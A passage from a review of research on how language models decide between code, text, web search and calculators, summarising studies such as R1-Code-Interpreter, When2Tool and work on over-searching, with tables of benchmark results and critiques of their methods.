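A separate guide adds time to every answer. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained the answering model itself to choose between code and text. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and 144 puzzle and reasoning tasks, keeping 37 of the tasks for testing.

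Training again began with imitation, this time of 6,500 conversations in which GPT-4o combined text and code and reached the right answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question five times. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A right answer gets 1 point. Following the required format adds 0.1, while breaking it and taking more than six turns each subtract 0.1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model uses code or text, so the model learns which to use only from whether its answer was right. By contrast, *Beacon* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, gives full credit for code only when none of the model's code-free attempts succeeded.

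At first, reinforcement learning improved the score by 27.4 points when training on a single task, but by only about 3 points when training on all 107 tasks together. Many questions were so easy or so hard that all five answers were right or all five were wrong, which left no difference to learn from. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance of its right-or-wrong reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

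The researchers therefore estimated $p$ for every question from 20 answers, five from each of four ways of using text and code. They ranked the questions by

$$\Pi = 4p(1-p),$$

which they call improvement potential. A question that the model gets right half the time has a potential of 1, one that it gets right 90% of the time has 0.36, and one that it never gets right has 0. Training started with the quarter of the questions that had the highest potential and added another quarter at each of three later stages. The final stage, which added the questions with the least potential, brought little improvement.

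This table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 37 test tasks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Text only | Always code | Free choice, untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 32.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 66.6 |
| 14 billion | 44.1 | 47.0 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 72.4 |

Before training, models of all three sizes did worse when they were free to choose than when they always used code. After training, the largest model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with Code Interpreter, which scored 70.9%. Getting better at choosing between code and text was only part of the reason, since the models also learned to write better programs and check their answers. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved less when it was trained on the same number of examples using only text or only code, so being able to switch contributed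 too.

The largest model also improved on tests outside the three collections. Its score rose from 40.1% to 50.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 30% to 42% on problems from a national mathematics competition. It still scored close to zero on some tasks, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the underlying model. A second round of reinforcement learning brought no further gain, and leaving out the imitation stage removed nearly all the benefit. Training the largest model took about 1,845 GPU hours.

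Stronger models may not need this much training. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) gave ordinary models a few worked examples and let them run code repeatedly. On eight tasks, several matched or beat the corresponding reasoning models, which developers train at great expense to think at length before answering.

### What has changed in newer models

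More capable models no longer avoid code. *From Proof to Program* (2025) measured how often models used a code interpreter on mathematics problems chosen to encourage its use. Claude Opus 4 used it on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, while models without extended reasoning used it much less. But models that used code more often did not always choose well, as some solutions reached the right answer but gave a program's output where the problem called for a derivation.

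The habit of relying on text when code would be safer has lasted longer. Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5, told to use code, wrote a program that produced the right answer, then gave a wrong answer from its own reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models, which often started long calculations in text, turned to code late and then checked the program's result in text. Its proposed remedy is to interrupt the model when it starts such a calculation, insert a remark that Python would be simpler and open a code block for the model to fill in.

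The 2026 test most similar to the old multiplication experiment is by Wu and colleagues, who offered models a calculator for products of up to seven factors and for squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. Across these and other tasks, including web search, they found that models still misjudged when they needed a tool. This is evidence that the general problem persists, but not necessarily that errors still peak at medium difficulty.

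*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated writing code from running it on 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the code scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in ordinary language. When the model wrote code but had to work out the result itself, the gain was 0.15 points. Almost all the benefit therefore came from running the code. This is a better explanation of why programs that restate a guess are useless, since evaluating one finished guess requires almost no computation.

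In a worked example from *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5.4 looked at the first 40 lines of a data file, then wrote a program to process the whole file and got the right answer. Gemma 3 27B, an older and smaller model, read the file into its prompt, tried to work out the answer from there and got it wrong.

Access to code still makes a large difference on hard mathematics. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tested models with and without a mathematical programming system. With the system, GPT-5.5's score rose from 67.7% to 75.2% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 66.2% to 73.7%. Both models averaged fewer than four calls to the system per problem. MiniMax M3 gained more, from 38.3% to 55.6%, but used 556,000 tokens per problem, compared with 34,000 for GPT-5.5.

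*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports an even larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 research-level mathematics questions. The model solved 68 with web search but no code, and 90 when it could also run programs. The second run also allowed the model more effort, so code may not explain the whole increase. Without code, the model often used up its token allowance on repeated searches and gave no answer to 16 questions. Models released later balanced code, search and reasoning much better.

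The benefit of running code also depends on whether the code can call the tools a task requires. *I-PTC* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require calls to other software tools. When agents were given a separate interpreter that could do calculations but not call those tools, the GPT models' scores stayed about the same and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell. When programs could call the tools directly, every model did better than with ordinary tool calls.

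## Searching the web or answering from memory

A correct program returns an exact result, but a web search can return a misleading page that leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wu and colleagues, who defined tool need and tool benefit, tested how well models decide whether to search, given that risk.

The study covered seven models and six tasks, three with a web search tool and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question under three conditions: without the tool, with a required tool call, and with a free choice of whether to use the tool. When a model searched, it wrote its own query and received the titles, addresses and short excerpts of up to five Google results.

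For the main search task, the researchers took 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations and asked the models to write a paragraph about each. Only 262 had a Wikipedia page. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers by splitting each into claims, checking them on the web and calculating the share that were correct. An answer with no claims scored zero, so saying that a name was unfamiliar scored no higher than making everything up.

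| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Searched on | Hindsight best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
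| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |

No model scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. Mistral never searched, which lowered its score by 0.13. (Another table in the paper gives Mistral 172 searches, but its score is identical to its no-search score, which fits zero better.) Llama always searched, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-Instruct nearly always did, which largely explains why they matched the always-search score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 lower than it would have by always searching, but made fewer than a third as many searches.

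The other two search tasks used real user queries and short factual questions. Across all three tasks, the models' own choices beat the better fixed policy in three of 21 cases, tied with it in 12 and did worse in six.

Always searching raised GPT-5.5's average by only 0.01, but choosing the better option for each question in hindsight would have raised it by another 0.08. Searching must therefore have improved some answers and worsened others by nearly as much. Part of that 0.08 is probably luck, because GPT-5.5 ran with randomness turned on.

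### When a search makes the answer worse

To see where searching helped, Wu and colleagues sorted answers by score into three bands: low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or more). They counted a question as needing a search if the answer without one scored below 0.9. For GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers to those questions and worsened 32% of the answers that were already in the high band. These percentages count only moves between bands, so they leave out an improvement from 0.2 to 0.8 but include a drop from 0.95 to 0.85.

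One of the answers that searching made worse was about "Sky Blue". Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and every claim was correct. Its search returned pages about a women's team in New Jersey and Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. The model then wrote about the two clubs instead of the colour. Its knowledge of them was weaker, so it got several details wrong and scored 0.58.

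On the real user queries, always searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45. When the model chose whether to search, it scored 0.57, one of the three cases where a model beat both fixed policies. On the short factual questions, always searching doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.38 to 0.76 but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. A developer therefore can't use results from one model or task to choose a fixed policy for another.

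Even a calculator, which makes no arithmetic mistakes, did not always help. On word problems with very large numbers, forcing models to use one lowered the scores of six of the seven and raised GPT-5.5's from 0.72 to 0.75. With the calculator, Llama corrected ten of its wrong answers but got 219 problems wrong that it had solved without it. On squares of large numbers, where the only difficulty is the arithmetic, the calculator raised four models' scores from 0.11 or less to at least 0.95, but Llama got all 1,000 problems wrong despite using it on every one.

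The search results depend on GPT-4o's grading, unlike the calculator results, which were scored by exact match with known answers. Three people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with 92% to nearly 100% of them. The researchers call this a limited check because two of the reviewers agreed with almost everything. The score also doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so a single true sentence can score as well as a full paragraph. Since GPT-4o checked claims on the web, it may have been more likely to confirm those that came from a search.

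### Asking a model whether it needs help

Wu and colleagues also asked each model, in separate runs, whether it needed a tool, whether it needed help and whether it knew the answer. None of these prompts mentioned web search, so the replies should reflect the model's estimate of its own knowledge more than its expectations of the tool. However, small changes in wording could noticeably alter the replies.

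The researchers inferred whether a model expected searching to help from whether it searched when free to choose. This is a looser measure, since a model might search out of habit. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help.

In a repeat of the main task with a different search engine, Perplexity, searching would have improved 173 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers. The model searched on 79 of these questions and missed the other 94, more than half. It also made 65 searches that brought no improvement. About 55% of its searches therefore helped, so it chose better than random picking, which would have helped about 35% of the time.

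### Spending a limited number of searches

If searches are expensive, a model has to save them for the questions where they will help most. Wu and colleagues gave each model an imaginary budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and set a price per search. At $100 each, it could afford 100 searches. The prompt included the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also gave the number of searches remaining, while the other left the model to work it out.

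Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to exceed the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it. When the models had to work out for themselves how much they had left, none of them controlled their spending. Mentioning the price also made most models' choices slightly less useful, and Llama's and Mistral's much less useful.

The researchers scored a model under a limit of $K$ searches by counting only the first $K$ it chose to make. If a model searches on almost every question, this amounts to searching on whichever questions come first. Gemma scored 0.67 with searches on 40% of the questions. Based on its scores with and without search, it would score about 0.68 with searches on an arbitrary 40%.

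To address this, Wu and colleagues trained a probe for each of the six open models to predict whether the model's answer would fall short without a search. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The system then ranked all the questions by predicted need for a search and searched on those at the top.

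With a limit of 40% on the main task, the probe improved five models' scores by 0.02 to 0.05 and left GPT-OSS-120B's unchanged. The comparison favours the probe, because it could rank all 500 questions before using any of its allowance, while the models had to decide on each question as it arrived, as they would in a live service.

Without a limit, the probe never scored higher than always searching. It matched that score for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B while skipping 28% and 30% of the searches. For the other four models, it skipped between 11% and 32% of searches and scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower.

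The researchers also trained probes to predict benefit, but these were less accurate than the probes for need. One measure of accuracy is how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the main task, GPT-OSS-120B's probes scored 0.78 for need and 0.69 for benefit, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's scored 0.78 and 0.58. The activations can reflect what the model knows, but the probe reads them before the search returns any pages. Adding a description of the search tool to the prompt did not reliably help, since the description is the same for every question.

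Searching whenever a probe predicts a need can lower a model's score if searches often do harm. On the real user queries, following the need probe made GPT-OSS-120B search on 68% of questions and lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.50, which is worse than never searching. The tests used the same kind of questions the probes were trained on, so they don't show whether one probe would work across tasks.

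### What makes a model search

Models in commercial products vary just as much in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. They then reran the searched prompts with search disabled and had a model rate both sets of answers out of 5.

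Searching raised the factual accuracy rating from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat and from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok. Claude, which searched most, was rated slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41), although its answers were more complete with search. These averages cover different prompts for each model, so they aren't a fair comparison of how well the models chose when to search.

The instructions in a product's system prompt explain only part of the variation in how often models search the web. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on 169 with o4-mini's.

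Amani and colleagues also found that answers received higher ratings on prompts where a model chose not to search, and concluded that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier. The researchers never made the models search on them, so the results can't show how many answers a search would have improved.

The wording of a question can also trigger a search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), a small preliminary study, tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about well-known facts and 200 about news published after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the 200 questions about well-known facts did. Both models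 searched on at least 98% of the news questions with such a cue, but on only 82% and 77% of those without.

This may also explain some of the variation between Wu and colleagues' tasks. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the names and terms but on all of the short factual questions. The prompts about names and terms were questions about what the model knew, which invites an answer from memory, while many of the factual questions mentioned a recent year or were about who currently held a position.

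### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no answer to find, and for these the best response is to say so or ask for clarification. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether access to search makes models less likely to do this. Their test set, OverSearchQA, has 594 unanswerable questions of three kinds:

- **Answer unknown.** The question asks about the future or an unsolved problem, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
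- **False premise.** The question assumes something untrue, such as that tigers lay eggs.
- **Missing context.** The question could mean several things. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

The researchers matched the 594 unanswerable questions with 594 answerable ones of similar length and subject, so that a model couldn't tell the two groups apart by style. Nine models attempted all 1,188 questions with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, giving credit for correct answers to answerable questions and for abstaining on unanswerable ones.

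With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but models abstained on only 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values; the absolute changes are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

Much of the average fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The nine models' published results average 53.6% without search, slightly less than the paper's figure. Excluding Hermes3-3B, the average falls from 52.7% to 50.2%. GPT-4o-mini fell by about six points, Qwen3-235B-Instruct barely changed, and Kimi-K2 improved by half a point.

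Grading errors make small changes like these hard to interpret. A human reviewer agreed with the grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labeled the response an abstention and the reviewer did not.

Searching can lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. When asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search replied that no verified location exists. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania that some people have linked to the legend. Search engines are good at finding speculation about unanswerable questions, but only 13% to 22% of the passages that models retrieved for such questions contained any warning that they had no answer.

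Models abstained on fewer than 20% of the unanswerable questions when all of the passages supported an answer, and on about 90% or more when all of them contained warnings. This doesn't prove that the warnings caused the abstentions, because people may be more likely to write about a false premise when it is obvious.

Even without search, models abstained on only about half of these questions, and on 28% of those with missing context, so search is not the main reason that models answer them.

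### The cost of each correct answer

To include the price of searching, Xie and colleagues introduced a measure called tokens per correctness. It divides the total cost of a set of questions by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct:

$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \big(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q\big)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

For question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens, including search results, and runs $n_q$ searches. The measure expresses all costs in output tokens, counting each token read as a quarter of an output token and each search as 500 output tokens.

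Suppose a model answers ten questions without searching. For each, it reads 100 tokens and writes 200, for a total of 200 + 25 = 225. If it gets six right, its TPC is 2,250 / 6 = 375. With one search per question, it reads 600 tokens and still writes 200, so the total per question is 200 + 150 + 500 = 850. If it gets eight right, its TPC is 8,500 / 8 ≈ 1,063.

The searches nearly tripled the TPC, but they also produced two more correct answers, using 3,125 tokens for each. That many tokens might be justified for a medical question but not for trivia, so a rise in TPC alone doesn't show that a model searched too much. In the experiment, search doubled the average TPC from 382 to 765 but made the models more accurate overall.

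The paper prices a search at 500 output tokens, which also seems too low. It derives this figure from a search service costing $5 per 1,000 queries and a model costing $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Using that figure would raise the TPC in the example with search to about 10,800.

TPC comparisons are easier to interpret when accuracy is similar. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, but barely changed its overall accuracy, which went from 60.4% to 60.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and its abstention rate fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. TPC doesn't show how much of the extra effort went into searching and how much into longer reasoning.

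### Attempts to reduce unnecessary searching

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six of the models. None of the remedies required training. Three changed the instructions, and the fourth added documents to the search collection.

| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Say that a question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
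| Also show worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents explaining why information is missing | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The changes to the instructions raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and reduced costs, but even with the best change, models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Models also scored up to two points lower on the answerable questions.

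Half of the questions in OverSearchQA are unanswerable, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If both kinds of error matter equally, the worked examples improve overall accuracy only when at least 12% of questions are unanswerable. Some of the examples also closely resembled the test questions, including one about a future US president, so the gain might be smaller on questions that are less like the examples.

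The added documents helped less, even though the researchers wrote ten for every question. The researchers suggest that the search tool often ranked these documents too low, or that ordinary pages outnumbered them in the results.

### Whether to search and when to stop

The two studies measure different decisions. Wu and colleagues gave each model one choice per question, so their results show whether it should have searched. Xie and colleagues allowed repeated searches, so a model could also go wrong by searching after it had enough information. A model that says it can't answer scores zero in the first study, but in the second it gets full credit if the question is unanswerable.

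To measure excess searches, Xie and colleagues took correct responses and removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last, and had the model answer again each time using what was left. On average, models had made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. Because the average is below one, many of the unnecessary searches were probably the only search on that question, so much of the excess comes from the decision to search at all rather than from failing to stop.

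Another test isolated the effect of searching longer by varying how many searches o4-mini could make with its own search tool. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no searches to 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three, then stayed about the same or fell slightly at higher limits. TPC rose from 722 with no searches to 4,661 with a limit of three and 9,120 with a limit of 19.

Knowing when to stop searching matters more on questions that require several pieces of evidence. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, studied Search-R1, a model trained to search repeatedly while it reasons. Before each search, Luo had a copy of the system answer using only the information collected so far. In 27.3% of cases this answer was already correct, so the search was unnecessary. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy on 200 questions from 46.5% to 51.5%,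 because later searches sometimes led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

That rule requires knowing the correct answer, so Luo trained a small model to judge when the evidence was sufficient. On 800 other questions, it reduced searches by only 3.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It stopped early 69 times, and 27 of those stops failed the study's test of whether stopping was safe. Running the judge also takes compute, which could outweigh the savings from fewer searches.

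Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents on 830 difficult questions. The agents searched a fixed collection in which people had marked the relevant documents. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

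Searching less would not necessarily have made gpt-oss-120b more accurate. Successful runs usually found their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones continued without finding what was missing. Long searches were therefore often the result of poor queries. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve at most 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, so a uniform limit would also cut off some runs that were going to succeed.

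A more flexible approach is to monitor whether each search still finds anything new. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, built a controller that does this from outside the agent and helps it choose its next step. On the same set of questions, it saved an average of 14 searches and improved accuracy by an average of 3%. *AutoSearch* (2026) instead trains the agent when to stop. It finds the earliest step where the agent can answer correctly, rewards the searches up to that point and penalises any that follow. Runs that never reach a correct answer also get a lower reward, so the agent can't raise its reward just by searching less.

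## Models that register a need for a tool but do not act on it

A model can choose the wrong route because it doesn't recognize which requests need a tool, or because it recognizes the need but doesn't act on it. The probes that Wu and colleagues trained point towards the second explanation, since they allocated a limited number of searches better than most of the models did. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation directly, and both concluded that models often have the relevant information internally but fail to use it.

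### The When2Tool benchmark

Sun and colleagues' When2Tool test has 18 environments, each with its own simulated tools and tasks. They cover the three kinds of need: calculation, knowledge and step-by-step execution. Fifteen environments have single-problem tasks, and the other three have tasks made of three problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Every task has an exact answer that a program can check. The table gives an example of each kind of need at each difficulty level.

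| Kind of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | Multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
| Knowledge | Year of the first Moon landing | Year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | Year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented event |
| Execution | Length of the word "hello" | Sum of the squares from 1 to 5 | Number of steps in a loop that repeats 111 times |

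The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, the models averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones. When the models had tools but no advice about when to use them, they made calls freely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

### What prompts could control

Sun and colleagues first tried to reduce calls by changing the instructions. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly had a large effect on some models, but it removed useful calls along with useless ones. Qwen3-14B made 0.59 fewer calls per easy task and 0.47 fewer per hard task. Its accuracy fell by 8.8 points on the easy tasks and 27.3 on the hard ones, which it could rarely solve without the tool.

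The three smaller Qwen models were harmed most, each losing 16 to 19 points overall. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B each made about a fifth fewer calls, but Qwen3-32B lost less than a point and Llama-3.3-70B gained a point. The same sentence can therefore harm one model but not another. A developer also can't use it to ask for, say, 30% fewer calls, because each wording produces one fixed result.

The second approach had the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points. But Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%. Both Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then didn't write the call in a form the software could execute. Llama-3.3-70B made no valid calls in 2,250 tasks. Because the models failed at producing the call, these results are weak evidence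 of whether they had judged their need for a tool correctly.

### Reading tool need from activations

Each layer of a model represents every token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. The activations at the last token of the prompt determine how the reply begins. For Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues combined the lists from all layers at that position, which gave 94,720 numbers per task.

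To train the probe, they had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labelled each one 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. They then fitted a formula that predicts the label from the activations:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains a weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The formula has about a hundred times more weights than there are training examples, so it can easily fit the training labels by chance. The researchers therefore penalised large weights and tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks.

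The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on AUROC, the ranking measure described in the previous section, on which guessing scores 0.5. The share of correct decisions is a separate measure. It was 85% to 89% when the researchers used a cut-off to turn the probes' probabilities into yes-or-no decisions.

### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, uses a probe's prediction of whether the model needs a tool to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted probability is below a threshold, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then writes the rest and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold reduces tool calls, so a developer can gradually adjust how often the model makes them. The probe adds less than a millisecond because it uses activations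 the model computes anyway.

With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. It removed 0.66 calls per easy task and 0.24 per hard task, so it was much more selective than the instruction to use tools sparingly. But the results differed greatly between models.

| Model | AUROC | Default accuracy | With Probe&Prefill | Default calls | With Probe&Prefill |
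|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

Without Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points. The probe probably contributed little to that model's gain, since its results barely changed when the researchers moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The model mostly ignored what the opening sentence said, so having any opening sentence may have helped. A stricter version of the method forces the reply to start with either a tool call or the final answer. This made Llama-3.3-70B comply, but its accuracy at the same threshold fell to 56.0%, perhaps because a model that has to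 start with the answer can't work it out first.

The probe did better than asking the model whether it could solve the task alone. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept the opening sentences but used the model's answer to choose between them. At about 0.76 calls per task, this scored 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good choices raised its accuracy to 91.3% but didn't reduce its calls, even when the researchers increased the examples from 900 to 6,000.

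Sun and colleagues also tried the method on six sets of factual questions that require web searches, using Qwen3-4B and probes trained on each set. On one set, 2WikiMultihopQA, it cut searches by 56% and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.2%. But telling the model in the prompt that tool use was mandatory cut searches by almost as much, 53%, with accuracy at 36.0%. On HotpotQA, the mandatory prompt more than halved the searches and left accuracy unchanged. So many of the eliminated searches were probably repeated searches on the same question, which is a different problem from deciding whether to search at all.

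### Comparing need with action

Cheng and colleagues used their strict rule, which counts a question as needing a tool unless the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten without one. They then gave four models a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | Factual questions |
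|---|---|---|
| Needed the tool and called it | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| Needed the tool but didn't call it | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| Didn't need the tool but called it | 38.2% | 13.2% |
| Didn't need the tool and didn't call it | 47.4% | 60.5% |
| Total mismatch (middle two rows) | 41.7% | 31.1% |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator and underused search, while the smaller Qwen3-4B did the reverse. No general instruction to call tools more or less often could fix both problems. Depending on the model, 26.5% to 54.0% of decisions about whether to call a tool on arithmetic questions did not match whether the model needed the tool. On factual questions, the range was 30.8% to 41.8%.

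According to the published counts, never calling the tool would have matched need more often than the model's own choices in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. If Qwen3-8B had never used the calculator, it would have mismatched on only the 14.5% of problems where it needed one. This doesn't justify removing the tools, because a missed call can lead to a wrong answer, while a needless one often only takes extra time.

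### Locating the error

To find out where these mismatches arise, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes for each model, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other to predict whether the model would call it. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses. This measure suits uneven data better than accuracy does, because a probe that always predicted "no need" for Qwen3-8B's arithmetic would be right 86% of the time without having learned anything.

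On both tasks, the action probe scored above 0.4 at most of the layers and token positions tested. The need probe did so across broad regions on arithmetic but in far fewer places on factual questions. Information about both need and action was therefore present to some degree.

A probe's weights define the direction in activation space along which its prediction rises fastest. If models called tools because they detected a need, the direction for needing a tool should be similar to the direction for calling one. The two were similar in some middle layers, but close to perpendicular at the last token in the late layers, which determine the first word of the reply. This is consistent with tool calls that don't depend on the detected need. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result mainly shows that no alignment was left.

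For each question, the researchers then compared whether the model needed the tool, what the need probe predicted, and what the model did. In the two models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by far the most common error was that the probe predicted correctly but the model took the wrong action. Cheng and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap". Many of these errors occurred when the probe was nearly certain, so they were not all borderline cases.

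However, this method favours that conclusion. The middle step is meant to represent what the model believes, but it is the output of a classifier that the researchers trained to predict the correct label. The more accurate the classifier is, the fewer errors can be assigned to the first stage. The rest count as failures to act, even if the model itself doesn't use the information the classifier relies on.

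In a more practical test, the researchers forced a tool call when the need probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise. The table gives the mismatch rate on questions not used to train the probe. The middle column gives the mismatch rate if the model never called a tool, calculated from the counts for the full datasets.

| Model and task | Own choice | Never call | Follow the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
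| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The probe beat both the model's own decisions and a fixed policy every time. But for Qwen3-8B's arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. The clearest evidence that the activations contain useful information comes from Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, where neither the model nor a fixed policy came close to the probe. The experiment measured how well tool calls matched the need for them, not how many more answers were right.

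Asking the models whether they needed a tool gave much worse results. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the models' yes-or-no answers had a correlation of between 0.07 and 0.23 with actual need on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B said no to every factual question. The models then mostly acted on their answers, so being asked first changed their behaviour on 18% to 49% of questions. A model may therefore behave quite differently in ordinary use than in a test that asks first.

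### What triggers a call

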